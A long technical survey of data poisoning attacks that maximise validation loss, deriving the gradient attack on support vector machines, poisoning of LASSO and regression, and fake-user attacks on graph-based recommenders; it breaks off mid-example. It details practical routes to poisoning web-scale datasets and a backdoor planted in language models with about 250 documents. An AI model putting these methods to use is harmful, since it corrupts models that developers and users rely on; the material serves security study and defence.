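# Data poisoning that maximises validation loss: attacks on support vector machines, graph recommenders and image classifiers compared

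## Choosing training samples to damage a model: the two-level problem

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training samples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attack may make a spam filter less accurate overall, cause an image classifier to get one particular photograph wrong, or lead a shop's recommender to promote one product. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

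An attacker can make some poison samples just by mislabelling data, but others are computed. To compute one, the attacker treats the sample as a set of numbers, works out which model would result from training on it, scores that model on held-out data, and adjusts the numbers to make the score worse. This nests one optimisation problem (training the model) inside another (choosing the sample), and most of the difficulty lies in how the two connect.

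### Who supplies the training data

Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data. A small training loss is weak evidence that the model will do well on new cases, because a flexible model can memorise its examples. Developers therefore hold back a validation set, for comparing versions of the model while choices remain open, and a test set, for a final estimate of performance on unseen cases. For an attacker, validation loss is the trained model's loss on clean held-out data used to score the attack. The victim need never see that data. A separate test set then shows whether the damage carries over to cases the attacker did not optimise against.

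Few developers write all their own training data, so outsiders can often add to it. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, point out that an attacker usually cannot edit an existing database but can often contribute to the next one. Security firms, for example, gather malware from public repositories and from honeypots (decoy machines left open to intruders), and anybody can send malware to a honeypot. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, imagine a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email and contributes to its training data by emailing people inside the organisation that uses it. An attacker can also post an image on a web page and wait for a data-collection program to pick it up.

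*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two practical ways to poison datasets collected from the web. The first exploits the fact that many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, from which each user downloads the images afresh. Some of those addresses belong to expired domains, and whoever buys a domain decides what later users download from it. For 60 US dollars, the team could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures; for 1,000 dollars, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets. The second method uses Wikipedia, whose snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit a page minutes before its turn, and the snapshot keeps the edit even after moderators undo it. The team told the maintainers of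 all ten datasets, and six adopted the recommended integrity checks.

In 2023 the same researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. There have been attempts since. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes people posting misleading material in the hope that future chatbots will absorb it. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports a study of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. It also notes later research in which popular chatbots cited domains associated with the network. But chatbots can find such pages through a live web search, so the citations do not show that poisoned training data changed a model. Smaller systems have absorbed bad data from outsiders. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements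 from its users in 2016. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), recounts how extremists mislabelled pictures of wheeled ovens to corrupt Google's image search.

### How the attacks differ

Poisoning happens before or during training. An evasion attack happens after training and leaves the model unchanged. The attacker alters the input, for example by sticking tape on a stop sign so that a car's camera misreads it. This doesn't work for an attacker who cannot change the input, such as the retailer above, who cannot rewrite the competitor's emails. A backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the input. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training samples and later puts the same trigger into an input to set off the learned behaviour.

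An indiscriminate attack tries to raise error on test data in general, while a targeted attack tries to change the output for a chosen instance or item and leave the rest mostly intact. NIST classifies indiscriminate poisoning under loss of availability because it makes the system useless to everybody, and notes that ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. A targeted attack barely changes those figures. Here "targeted" always refers to the chosen instance or item, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses it for an attack that aims at a chosen *wrong label*, whichever instance it concerns.

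A targeted attack is nearly trivial if the attacker can label samples, because they can add the target itself to the training data with the wrong label and let the model memorise it. In a clean-label attack, the attacker does not control the labels, and every poison sample carries the label that an honest human labeller would give it. NIST considers this setting realistic because many systems get their labels from a source the attacker cannot reach. In malware detection, for example, anybody may submit a file, but antivirus programs assign its label.

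Attackers also differ in how much they know about the learning system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker does not know the system, and grey-box covers everything between. The boundaries are loose in practice. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker see the training data, which they admit is generally unrealistic but defend as a worst-case analysis. Shafahi and colleagues give the attacker the network and its parameters but none of the training data, reasoning that developers often reuse published networks. An attacker who lacks access can train a surrogate model, a substitute for the target system, and hope that poison made for the surrogate also works on the target. Cinà and colleagues found in their survey that most black-box poisoning works this way.

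The poisoning budget is the number or share of training samples that the attacker may control. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, allow at most *m* fake users, each rating at most *n* items, partly because a user who rates thousands of products would stand out. The number of samples an attack needs can stay roughly constant while their share of the training data falls. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smallest model and 0.00016%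 for the largest. The documents followed a fixed recipe and their content was not optimised, so the experiment does not show how much a carefully computed sample would add.

### The two-level problem

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, write the indiscriminate attack with one poison sample as follows:

```
maximise over x_p:    L(D_val, θ*)

where θ* minimises over θ:    L_train(D_tr ∪ {(x_p, y_p)}, θ)

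subject to:    x_lb ≤ x_p ≤ x_ub
```

The poison sample has features x_p and a label y_p. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, x_p is a list of 784 brightness values. The attacker fixes y_p beforehand and adjusts only x_p. D_tr is the clean training data, and the symbol ∪ adds the poison sample to it. θ is any setting of the model's parameters, and θ* is the setting that training finds by minimising the training loss L_train. That loss often includes a penalty on large parameters, known as regularisation. D_val is the attacker's clean validation set, and L is the loss on it. The last line keeps each feature between a lower bound x_lb and an upper bound x_ub, since a pixel cannot be darker than black, for example. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) states the condition more generally, requiring that the poison stay within a feasible domain of valid data points.

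The top line is the outer problem, the attacker's choice. The middle line is the inner problem, the system's training in response. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation. The two goals conflict, because training looks for parameters with low error and the attacker looks for a sample that gives those parameters high error on similar data.

The poison sample does not appear in D_val. It cannot raise the validation loss directly, and if training ignored it the loss would not move at all. Everything the attacker achieves goes through θ*. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope that the attacker needs is therefore a product:

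```
dL/dx_p  =  (dL/dθ at θ*) × (dθ*/dx_p)
```

This product is the hypergradient, which some papers call the metagradient. The left factor is easy to compute because it is the same gradient that any training program already computes, but taken on validation data. The right factor, which measures how the *outcome of training* changes when one training sample changes slightly, is harder to compute.

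An attacker could measure how a poison sample affects validation loss by changing the sample and training the model again. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, stress that θ* needs retraining for every candidate x_p. To estimate the slope for a 784-pixel image by nudging each pixel in turn, an attacker would train the model 785 times, including one run without a nudge. A hundred steps along that slope would take 78,500 training runs for a single poison image, which is tedious for a small linear classifier and infeasible for a large neural network. For some models, implicit differentiation removes the need for a separate run per pixel. The trained parameters of these models satisfy a known equation, and differentiating that equation gives dθ*/dx_p.

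In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker perturbs the numbers that a regression model learns to predict, on real training points and within a total budget, to maximise the loss on a clean validation set. The validation error more than doubled from its clean value of 8.48, although the allowed perturbation was only 3% of the size of those numbers taken together. The attack also worked on test data that the attacker had not used.

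A two-level attack does not have to maximise validation loss, however. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) puts classification error on clean validation data in the outer problem and classes the result as an indiscriminate attack. For recommenders, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) keeps the two levels but uses a general "attack loss" in the outer problem, which may measure the rank of one item. A targeted attack on a classifier can even aim for *low* loss on ordinary validation data, to avoid being noticed, while causing the wrong answer on the target.

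### A worked example: poisoning an average

The smallest useful case is a model with a single parameter, its prediction, which is the mean of its training data. Suppose nine clean training points have mean 0, and the attacker may add one point p anywhere between −5 and 5. The attacker's validation data also have mean 0, and the loss is the average squared distance between the prediction and the data.

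Training picks the θ that minimises the sum of squared distances to all ten points. At the minimum, the distances above and below θ cancel. The nine clean points sum to 0, which leaves p − 10θ* = 0, and so

```
θ* = p/10
```

The average squared distance from the validation data to a prediction θ is the variance of the data plus θ². The attacker cannot change the variance, so the poison raises the loss by (p/10)², or p²/100. The derivative of this increase with respect to p is p/50.

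| Poison point p | Trained parameter θ* | Rise in validation loss | Slope p/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The slope splits into the two factors of the hypergradient. The validation loss changes with the parameter at a rate of 2θ*, or p/5. The parameter changes with the poison at a rate of 1/10, which follows from differentiating the equation p − 10θ* = 0, a one-line piece of implicit differentiation. Multiplied together they give p/50. The gradient passes through the trained parameter, and the factor of 1/10 is all the leverage the attacker has. With 99 clean points instead of nine it shrinks to 1/100, and the largest possible rise in loss falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. If the developer deletes the point before taking the mean, the factor is zero and no choice of p matters. (For an average, then, the attacker's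 *share* of the data decides the damage, unlike in the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, where the number of documents did. A rule of thumb about budgets from one kind of attack may fail for another.)

At p = 0 the slope is zero, so an attacker who starts there and follows the gradient never moves, even though either end of the interval would do damage. Zero is the attacker's worst choice, because the resulting prediction minimises validation loss. Starting at 0.1 leads up to 5, and starting at −0.1 leads down to −5. The two ends do equal damage here, but they need not in a real model, and a gradient method may stop at a poor local maximum depending on where it starts. Biggio and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own attack, where a badly placed first point can lose all influence on the classifier and halt the search.

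The slope is also nonzero everywhere else, so past the starting point the loss keeps rising until p hits the limit, where it reaches its maximum of 0.25. Widening the interval to run from −10 to 10 raises the maximum to 1. A measurement of an attack's damage is therefore hard to interpret without the allowed range. The wider range helps the attacker partly because the inner problem fits a mean, which keeps shifting as an outlier moves further away. If it fitted a median instead, the model would react the same way to any p beyond the largest clean point, and widening the interval would not increase the damage.

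### Three attacks under one description

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. Biggio and colleagues add a mislabelled point to its training data and move that point step by step to make the classifier worse. Fang and colleagues attack a recommender that works by random walks over a graph of users and items. They add fake users and choose their ratings so that the system recommends one target item to as many real users as possible. Shafahi and colleagues slightly alter a correctly labelled image so that a network retrained with it misclassifies one other, unaltered image.

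People understandably group these attacks, since all three compute their poison by optimisation instead of guessing it. Xu and colleagues describe the attack on support vector machines and the poison frogs attack almost side by side, as examples of poisoning image classifiers. NIST separates those two, describing the first as maximising a loss and the second as using a procedure called feature collision. This section tests whether all three attacks "maximise validation loss" by writing down, for each one, the quantity that the attacker optimises and the computation that links it to the poison samples.

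## Poisoning a support vector machine by gradient ascent

The attack by Biggio and colleagues fits the two-level problem exactly. The inner problem trains a support vector machine (SVM), and the attacker uses gradient ascent to raise the validation loss, taking small steps along the hypergradient. The attacker can compute the hypergradient by implicit differentiation because a trained SVM satisfies a short list of equations.

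### How a support vector machine learns

An SVM gives each input x a score f(x) and assigns the input to class +1 or −1 by the sign of that score. In the linear case, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant called the bias. The boundary between the classes lies where the score is 0. Two margin lines run parallel to it, where the score is +1 and −1. The strip between them, called the margin, has width 2/‖w‖, so smaller weights give a wider margin.

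Training balances a wide margin against violations, which are points that fall on the wrong side of their own margin line. The hinge loss measures each violation as max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where y is the label and f(x) is the score. A positive example with a score of 1.3 has zero loss. One with a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 even though it is classified correctly, and one with a score of −0.5 has a loss of 1.5. Training minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the hinge losses, where the constant C sets how much the violations count.

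The same classifier has a second form, with one number per training point instead of one per feature:

```
f(x)  =  Σ_i  α_i y_i K(x_i, x)  +  b
```

α_i is the dual variable of training point i. It ranges from 0 to C and measures how strongly that point influences the classifier. K is the kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs. The linear kernel is the inner product and gives a straight boundary. The RBF (radial basis function) kernel, exp(−γ‖x_i − x‖²/2), falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart and allows a curved boundary.

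Write g_i = y_i f(x_i) − 1 for the amount by which a training point clears its own margin line. After training, every point belongs to one of three groups:

| Group | Position | g_i | Dual variable α_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve point | Beyond its margin line, on the correct side | above 0 | 0 |
| Margin support vector | On its margin line | 0 | between 0 and C |
| Error support vector | Inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary | below 0 | C |

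A reserve point has a coefficient of zero, so deleting it would not change the classifier. An error support vector's coefficient is already at its maximum. When another training point moves slightly, only the coefficients of the margin support vectors adjust.

### The attacker's objective

The attacker adds one poison sample x_p with an arbitrary but fixed label y_p. Biggio and colleagues call the class of that label the attacking class and the other one the attacked class. The attacker also draws a validation set and solves

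```
maximise over x_p:    L(x_p)  =  Σ_k  max(0, −g_k)
```

where k runs over the validation samples and g_k = y_k f(x_k) − 1 comes from the SVM trained on the clean data plus the poison. Since −g_k equals 1 − y_k f(x_k), each term is a hinge loss. "Maximising validation loss" is therefore a literal description of this attack.

The attacker wants to cause misclassifications, but the gradient of the error count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient ascent cannot use it. The attack instead maximises the hinge loss, which does provide a usable gradient. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a book chapter that revisits the attack, also explains why the loss is measured on a separate validation set. The attacker aims to increase error on new data, and measuring the loss on the training data would require an extra regularisation term.

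### Deriving the gradient

Take a validation sample with g_k below 0. Samples above 0 contribute no loss, and a tiny shift of the poison leaves them that way. Let Q_kj stand for y_k y_j K(x_k, x_j), the similarity of two points with a plus sign if their labels agree and a minus sign if they differ. Then

```
g_k  =  Σ_j Q_kj α_j  +  Q_kp α_p  +  y_k b  −  1
```

where j runs over the clean training points. Moving the poison changes its similarity to sample k, and it also changes the dual variables and the bias, because the SVM trains on the moved point.

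Biggio and colleagues now assume that the shift is too small to push any training point from one group into another. Reserve points then stay at 0 and error support vectors stay at C, which leaves only the dual variables of the margin support vectors (collectively α_s) and the bias b free to move. The derivation holds the poison's own α_p fixed too. This is exact when the poison is an error support vector, since α_p then equals C. Writing d for the small change that follows when one feature of x_p moves,

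```
dg_k  =  α_p dQ_kp  +  Q_ks dα_s  +  y_k db
```

The kernel gives dQ_kp directly. The changes dα_s and db come from the optimality conditions. Every margin support vector must still have g = 0 after retraining, and the sum of y_j α_j over all training points must still be 0. Differentiating both conditions gives

```
Q_ss dα_s  +  y_s db  =  −α_p dQ_sp
y_s · dα_s  =  0
```

This is the implicit differentiation of the average example, with several equations in place of one. With m margin support vectors there are m + 1 linear equations and m + 1 unknowns. If Q_ss has an inverse, the solution is

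```
db    =  −(α_p/ζ) v·dQ_sp
dα_s  =  −α_p Q_ss⁻¹ dQ_sp  −  v db

where  v = Q_ss⁻¹ y_s   and   ζ = y_s · v
```

Substituting these into dg_k and adding up the validation samples that contribute loss gives the hypergradient:

```
dL  =  − Σ over k with g_k < 0 of  ( α_p dQ_kp + Q_ks dα_s + y_k db )
```

The minus sign is there because L sums −g_k. Biggio and colleagues' final formula omits it, as does the one in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. An attacker who followed the printed formula would lower the validation loss. The loss rises in the reported experiments, so the error is probably only in the printed formula, not the program. The conference version by Biggio and colleagues also omits a factor of ζ, which the later version restores.

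What remains is the derivative of the kernel itself, since dQ_ip is y_i y_p times dK(x_i, x_p):

| Kernel | K(x_i, x_p) | Derivative with respect to x_p |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x_i · x_p | x_i |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖x_i − x_p‖²/2) | γ K(x_i, x_p) (x_i − x_p) |

The paper multiplies each derivative by the step size because it differentiates along the step. This factor makes no difference, since the attacker later rescales the gradient to length 1. The method works with any differentiable kernel. The poison enters the gradient only through the kernel's derivatives, so the attacker can compute an image even when the SVM works in a transformed space where images cannot be written out explicitly. Earlier attacks on non-linear kernels could construct their points only in that transformed space.

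The matrix in the linear system does not depend on which pixel changes, so one inversion is enough for all 784 pixels.

### A four-point example

Four training points are enough to check the formula by hand. The example uses a linear kernel in the plane, with C = 1. Two positive points, A and D, are at (1, 0) and (0, 0), and one negative point, B, is at (−1, 0). The attacker copies D, flips the copy's label to negative, and moves it up to (0, h). The validation set is a single positive sample at (0.5, 1).

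For h between 0 and 1, training gives w = (1, −h) and b = 0. A and B are margin support vectors with dual variables of ½, and D and the poison are error support vectors with dual variables of 1. The validation sample's score is 0.5 − h, so its hinge loss is 0.5 + h, and the true slope of the loss with respect to h is +1.

The formula gives the same result. Sliding the poison upwards does not change its inner product with A or B, so dα_s and db are both 0 and only the direct term remains. The poison and the validation sample have opposite labels and an inner product of h, so Q_kp is −h and its derivative is −1. The minus sign in front makes dL equal to +1; without it, dL would be −1 and the attacker would slide the poison the wrong way.

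A sideways move has no effect. The direct term is not zero, but the dual variables of A and B change by just enough to cancel it, because those two points fix the horizontal weight at 1. An attacker who used only the direct term, forgetting that the SVM retrains, would wrongly calculate a nonzero slope.

| Height h of the poison | Group of the poison | Vertical weight | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
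| 0 | Error support vector | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Error support vector | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | Error support vector | −0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1.0 | On its own margin line | −1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | Margin support vector | −0.67 | 1.17 |
| 2.0 | Margin support vector | −0.50 | 1.00 |

At h = 1 the poison reaches its own margin line and changes group. Beyond that height its dual variable shrinks as 1/h², the vertical weight shrinks as 1/h, and the loss falls. The attacker's best position in this example is h = 1, where the assumption behind the gradient no longer holds.

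### From the gradient to an attack

The algorithm puts the gradient inside a loop:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy any point of the attacked class, flip its label and add the copy to the training data.
3. Update the SVM.
4. Compute the gradient on the validation set, rescale it to length 1, and move the poison a small fixed distance in that direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the validation loss rises by less than a preset amount.

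Biggio and colleagues make the update with a method that Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio published in 2001, which adjusts the existing solution instead of training from scratch.

The steps must be small because the gradient is valid only while the three groups keep the same members. In the example above, an attacker at h = 0.9 who takes a step of 0.6 expects the loss to rise to 2.0, but it falls to 1.17. The largest step that leaves the groups unchanged is difficult to calculate in general. Gradient ascent usually uses a line search, which tries several step lengths and keeps a good one, but each long trial step would take a lot of computation to update the SVM, so the attack uses many tiny steps instead.

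Gradient ascent can also stall. Every term of the gradient contains the factor α_p, either explicitly or through dα_s and db, so the gradient is zero if the poisoning point becomes a reserve point, where α_p is 0. This happens when the SVM already classifies the point according to its label and the point lies beyond the margin. A copy of a point from the attacked class with its label flipped usually starts far from this condition, unlike a point near the edge of the attacking class.

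With a linear kernel, a point's influence grows with its distance from the origin, and the validation loss may have no peak near the data, so the search can move the poisoning point ever further away. Biggio and colleagues describe the error surface as unbounded and stop the search when the point gets too far from the training data. But the loss cannot grow forever, because the penalty on w during training limits the size of the weights. With an RBF kernel, the derivative approaches zero far from the data, and the loss can have peaks close to the data.

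### What one point did to a digit classifier

Biggio and colleagues first tested the attack on a two-dimensional problem where they could check it by brute force. They drew 25 training points and 500 validation points per class from two clouds, centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. The clouds overlap slightly, so even the ideal boundary misclassifies about 2.6% of points. They then trained an SVM with the poison at every position on a grid to map the whole error surface.

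The attack did well when compared with that map. With the linear kernel, the poison point moved to a corner of the permitted box, which ran from −4 to 4 in each direction. With the RBF kernel, it stopped at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which was also the position with the highest classification error in the area. The hinge loss and the classification error had similar surfaces, which supports using the hinge loss as a stand-in for the error. The damage was modest. Judging by the colour scales of the maps, no position raised the error much above 6% for the linear kernel or 3.5% for the RBF kernel.

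The better-known results come from linear SVMs trained with C = 1 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. There were three pairs of digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0), each with 100 training images and 500 validation images, and MNIST's own test images were kept for the final measurement. A single poison image, about 1% of the training data, raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

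The error curves begin with the flipped copy before any optimisation, so their starting point is a baseline of one random label flip. The error then climbs well above that baseline, and the gradient accounts for the increase. During optimisation, the lower stroke of the 7 straightens until it resembles a 1, the bottom of the 9 grows rounder like that of an 8, and a ring of noise appears around the 4, as if to make it a 0. The validation error was higher than the test error. The authors attribute this to the smaller sample, but the attacker had also tuned the image against the validation samples, which would have the same effect.

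The 2012 paper does not explain how these example runs were chosen, but *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* says that each is the best of five attempts from different starting images. The 15–20% figure therefore reflects a lucky start. Reporting the best attempt is still fair to the defender, because restarts take computing time but use none of the attacker's poisoning budget.

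The team also ran the attack with several points, optimising them one after another and averaging the results over many random choices of training and validation images. Without restarts, the attacker needed to poison at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error. The error rose steadily as the share of poison grew to 8%, but its variance was high, which the team attributes to the small datasets. The plots cover only the optimised attack, so they don't show how much damage the same number of random label flips would have done.

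### What the attacker needs

Biggio and colleagues describe the attacker's need to control labels as an important practical limitation. The attack starts from a mislabelled point, such as a 7 labelled "1", and the point must still enter the training data with that label after it has begun to look like a 1. The attack therefore does not suit the clean-label setting.

The attacker must also turn the computed features back into a real object. This is trivial for an image of a digit, because the features are the pixels. It is harder for an email, because the program that extracts features may count words, normalise the counts and discard information. The paper leaves open how to find a message that produces the required features.

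When the method adds several poisoning points, it finds the best position for each one given those already in place and then leaves it fixed, although moving the points together might do more damage. The method also lacks a principled way to choose which images to start from.

The attacker also needs the training data, because every step solves the SVM on it. Biggio and colleagues suggested using a surrogate set from the same source instead, but did not test one in 2012. Whether a surrogate works depends on how much the best attack would change with a different sample from that source, and the evidence from feature selection is mixed.

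### Feature selection and regression

Only the equations in the derivation are specific to SVMs. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, applied the same derivation to three methods that fit a linear function with a squared loss and a penalty on the weights. LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero and so selects features. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squares, which shrinks weights without removing them. The elastic net mixes the two penalties.

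Training for these methods ends where the slope of the penalised loss is zero. Differentiating that condition gives one linear system for the changes in the weights and the bias, and its matrix consists mainly of averages over the training data. As with the SVM, the result holds only for small moves of the poisoning point, because a larger move may add a feature to LASSO's selection or remove one.

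Xiao and colleagues use a slightly different objective from the 2012 attack. They maximise the penalised loss on the attacker's clean copy of the training data, excluding the poison points, and use no separate validation set. Their attack also handles several poison points better. It cycles through them, moving each a little at a time, and uses a line search to set the step size.

The test case was a detector of malicious PDF files. Each of its 114 features counted how often a keyword occurred in a file, up to a limit of 20. Like the box in the SVM experiment, this limit constrains the attacker, who could otherwise influence training at will by stuffing a file with keywords. The team trained the models on 300 files, tested them on 5,000 and averaged the results over five random splits. With 75 poison files added, 20% of the total, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. The elastic net and ridge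 regression did slightly better, which suggests that the choice of regularisation can offer some protection. Random label flips did far less damage, and here the comparison covers the whole range of budgets.

Feature selection failed at much lower levels of poisoning than accuracy did. Xiao and colleagues compared the features chosen with and without poison, using an index that is 1 for identical choices and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With less than 5% poison, LASSO's index was close to 0. An attack too small to ruin the detector would therefore mislead a developer who uses LASSO to learn which keywords matter.

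The same experiment also tested an attacker who could not see the training data and used another 300 files of the same kind instead. This attack did about as much damage. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that hiding the data can protect the defender in some problems. It constructs a LASSO problem in which, with high probability, the model narrowly fails to select one "unstable" feature, and a few poison samples can cause it to be selected. An attacker who sees the data can identify that feature and succeed, while one who doesn't has to guess among all the features and usually fails. Because the proof shows only that such problems exist, and the PDF experiment used real-world data, keeping the training set secret is not a reliable defence.

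Newer work on regression addresses the group changes that forced the 2012 attack to take tiny steps. For example, *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* attacks an elastic net by perturbing only the responses (the numbers to predict). The slope of the attacker's objective jumps whenever a weight reaches zero or leaves it. The algorithm therefore smooths the inner problem slightly, computes the hypergradient at several nearby perturbations, and combines the results into one reliable direction for the next step.

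With 100 training points and 50 features, the strongest variant of the algorithm raised the average validation error from 8.48 to 17.0, and the other variants raised it to between 16.0 and 16.8. A random search through 2,000 permitted perturbations raised it to only 11.3. On the test data, the error was about 13.3 after the optimised attack and 10.7 after the random search, so some of the damage was specific to the validation set, but much of it carried over. Computing the hypergradient at five nearby perturbations worked as well as computing it at 101, and cut the running time from 34 seconds to 3.

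The 3% budget in this experiment limits the *squared* length of the perturbation to about 3% of the squared length of the response vector. The perturbation itself can therefore be about 17% as long as the response vector, since the square root of 0.03 is about 0.17. The attacker can also spread it over every training point, which requires a different kind of access from adding one image to a hundred.

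All these attacks stop at a local maximum, so their results show damage that an attacker can achieve, but not the most that is possible. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, looked for an upper bound. Logistic regression is a linear classifier with a smooth loss, so it has no groups of points to keep intact. With a penalty on the squared weights, training has a single solution, the only point where the gradient of the training objective is zero. The attacker can replace the inner training problem with that condition as a constraint, which leaves one optimisation problem over the poison features and the model's weights. The objective is the loss on the clean training data, and the poison labels are again fixed in advance.

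The single problem is exact but still hard to solve, because the constraint contains curved functions and products of unknowns. Costa and colleagues rewrite it so that only the products make it hard, and derive limits on how large each unknown can be. A general-purpose solver can then divide up the possible values and prove, region by region, that no attack exceeds a certain loss. On eight datasets, their version gave much tighter upper bounds on the loss than the original formulation within the same time limit. Attacks found by local search worsened predictions on most of the datasets, but it remained difficult to prove that any of them was the worst possible. They report that Guedes-Ayala and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in earlier work on ridge regression, and could solve only toy examples to a proven optimum.

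## Promoting an item in a graph-based recommender with fake users

Fang and colleagues attack a recommender that computes its output by solving an equation instead of training a model. The attacker can differentiate this equation, as in the SVM attack, but has a different goal. The attacker wants to promote one item and gains nothing from making the other recommendations worse.

### Fake users before optimisation

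Many recommenders suggest items to a person based on other people's ratings. An attacker can therefore register fake accounts, give the target item the top rating from each one, and rate some other items, called filler items, so that the accounts resemble real people's. Attackers used this practice, known as shilling, long before anyone optimised the fake ratings.

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested two attacks on data from 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In the random attack, each fake user rates the filler films at random around the overall average of 3.6 stars out of 5. In the average attack, the ratings vary around each film's own average, which many sites publish. Both attacks promoted 22 films at once. Against a system that looks for users with similar tastes, 100 fake users running the average attack raised the number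 of target films in a typical top-40 list from 0.57 to about 11.5. Against a system that looks for similar items, no version of either attack raised the number above 1.

A year later, *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, described attacks that choose the filler items more carefully. A bandwagon attack pairs the target with bestsellers, which many real users have rated. A segmented attack pairs it with the favourites of one group, so someone promoting a children's fantasy book might give top ratings to both that book and the Harry Potter series. The segmented attack also works against systems that compare items.

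The review *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) notes that such heuristic attacks are quick and require few resources but may be imprecise, and that their uniform pattern can make them easy to detect. They also do not use the system's own calculations, which Fang and colleagues use to attack a type of recommender that eBay and Huawei's app store have deployed.

### A recommender with no trained weights

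A graph-based recommender stores ratings as a graph whose nodes are users and items. Each rating is an edge between a user and an item, weighted by its number of stars. To make recommendations for user u, the system simulates a random walk from u. At each step, the walker either jumps back to u, with a fixed restart probability α, or follows an edge from its current node, choosing heavier edges more often.

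Over a long walk, the share of time the walker spends at each node settles to a fixed value, called the node's stationary probability. An item scores highly if many short, heavy paths connect it to u. The system removes the items u has already rated and recommends the N highest-scoring items that remain, called the top-N list. In *Supervised Random Walks*, Backstrom and Leskovec (2010) used the same kind of walk to suggest friends on Facebook. They explain that the higher the restart probability, the closer the walk stays to its starting point. The survey *Recommender Systems with Random Walks* (2017) lists as an advantage that such a walk can combine ratings with other network data, such as social links.

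The stationary probabilities for user u form a vector p that satisfies

```
p  =  (1 − α) Qᵀ p  +  α e_u

where   Q_xy  =  r_xy / (sum of all ratings at node x)
```

Here r_xy is the rating on the edge between x and y, so Q_xy is the probability that a walker at x who does not restart goes to y. The vector e_u has a 1 in the position of u and zeros elsewhere. Qᵀ, the transpose of Q, is Q with its rows and columns exchanged. This is a fixed-point equation, which means its solution is the vector p that the calculation on the right leaves unchanged. The system finds p by starting from any probabilities and repeating the calculation until they stop changing.

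The ratings go directly into Q, so a fake user's ratings change Q and therefore p. No step of this procedure fits weights to data. Solving the fixed-point equation replaces the inner problem, although it minimises no loss.

Fang and colleagues print the equation with Q where it should have Qᵀ. Row x of Q contains the probabilities of leaving x, but the score of x depends on the probabilities of arriving there, which are in column x. Backstrom and Leskovec, whose loss function the attack borrows, write the equation correctly. On a graph like this one, the printed version multiplies each node's true score by u's total rating weight and divides it by the node's own, which strongly favours items with few ratings. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, unpopular items almost never reached a top-ten list without an attack, so their program probably used the right matrix.

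### One fake user, worked through

Suppose user u has given item A 5 stars and rated nothing else. The attacker wants to promote item B, which nobody has rated. A fake user v rates B with 5 and A with some weight w between 0 and 5. The restart probability is 0.3, so the walker follows an edge with probability 0.7. The four stationary probabilities satisfy

```
p_u  =  0.3  +  0.7 × 5/(5+w) × p_A
p_A  =  0.7 × p_u  +  0.7 × w/(5+w) × p_v
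p_v  =  0.7 × w/(5+w) × p_A  +  0.7 × p_B
p_B  =  0.7 × 5/(5+w) × p_v
```

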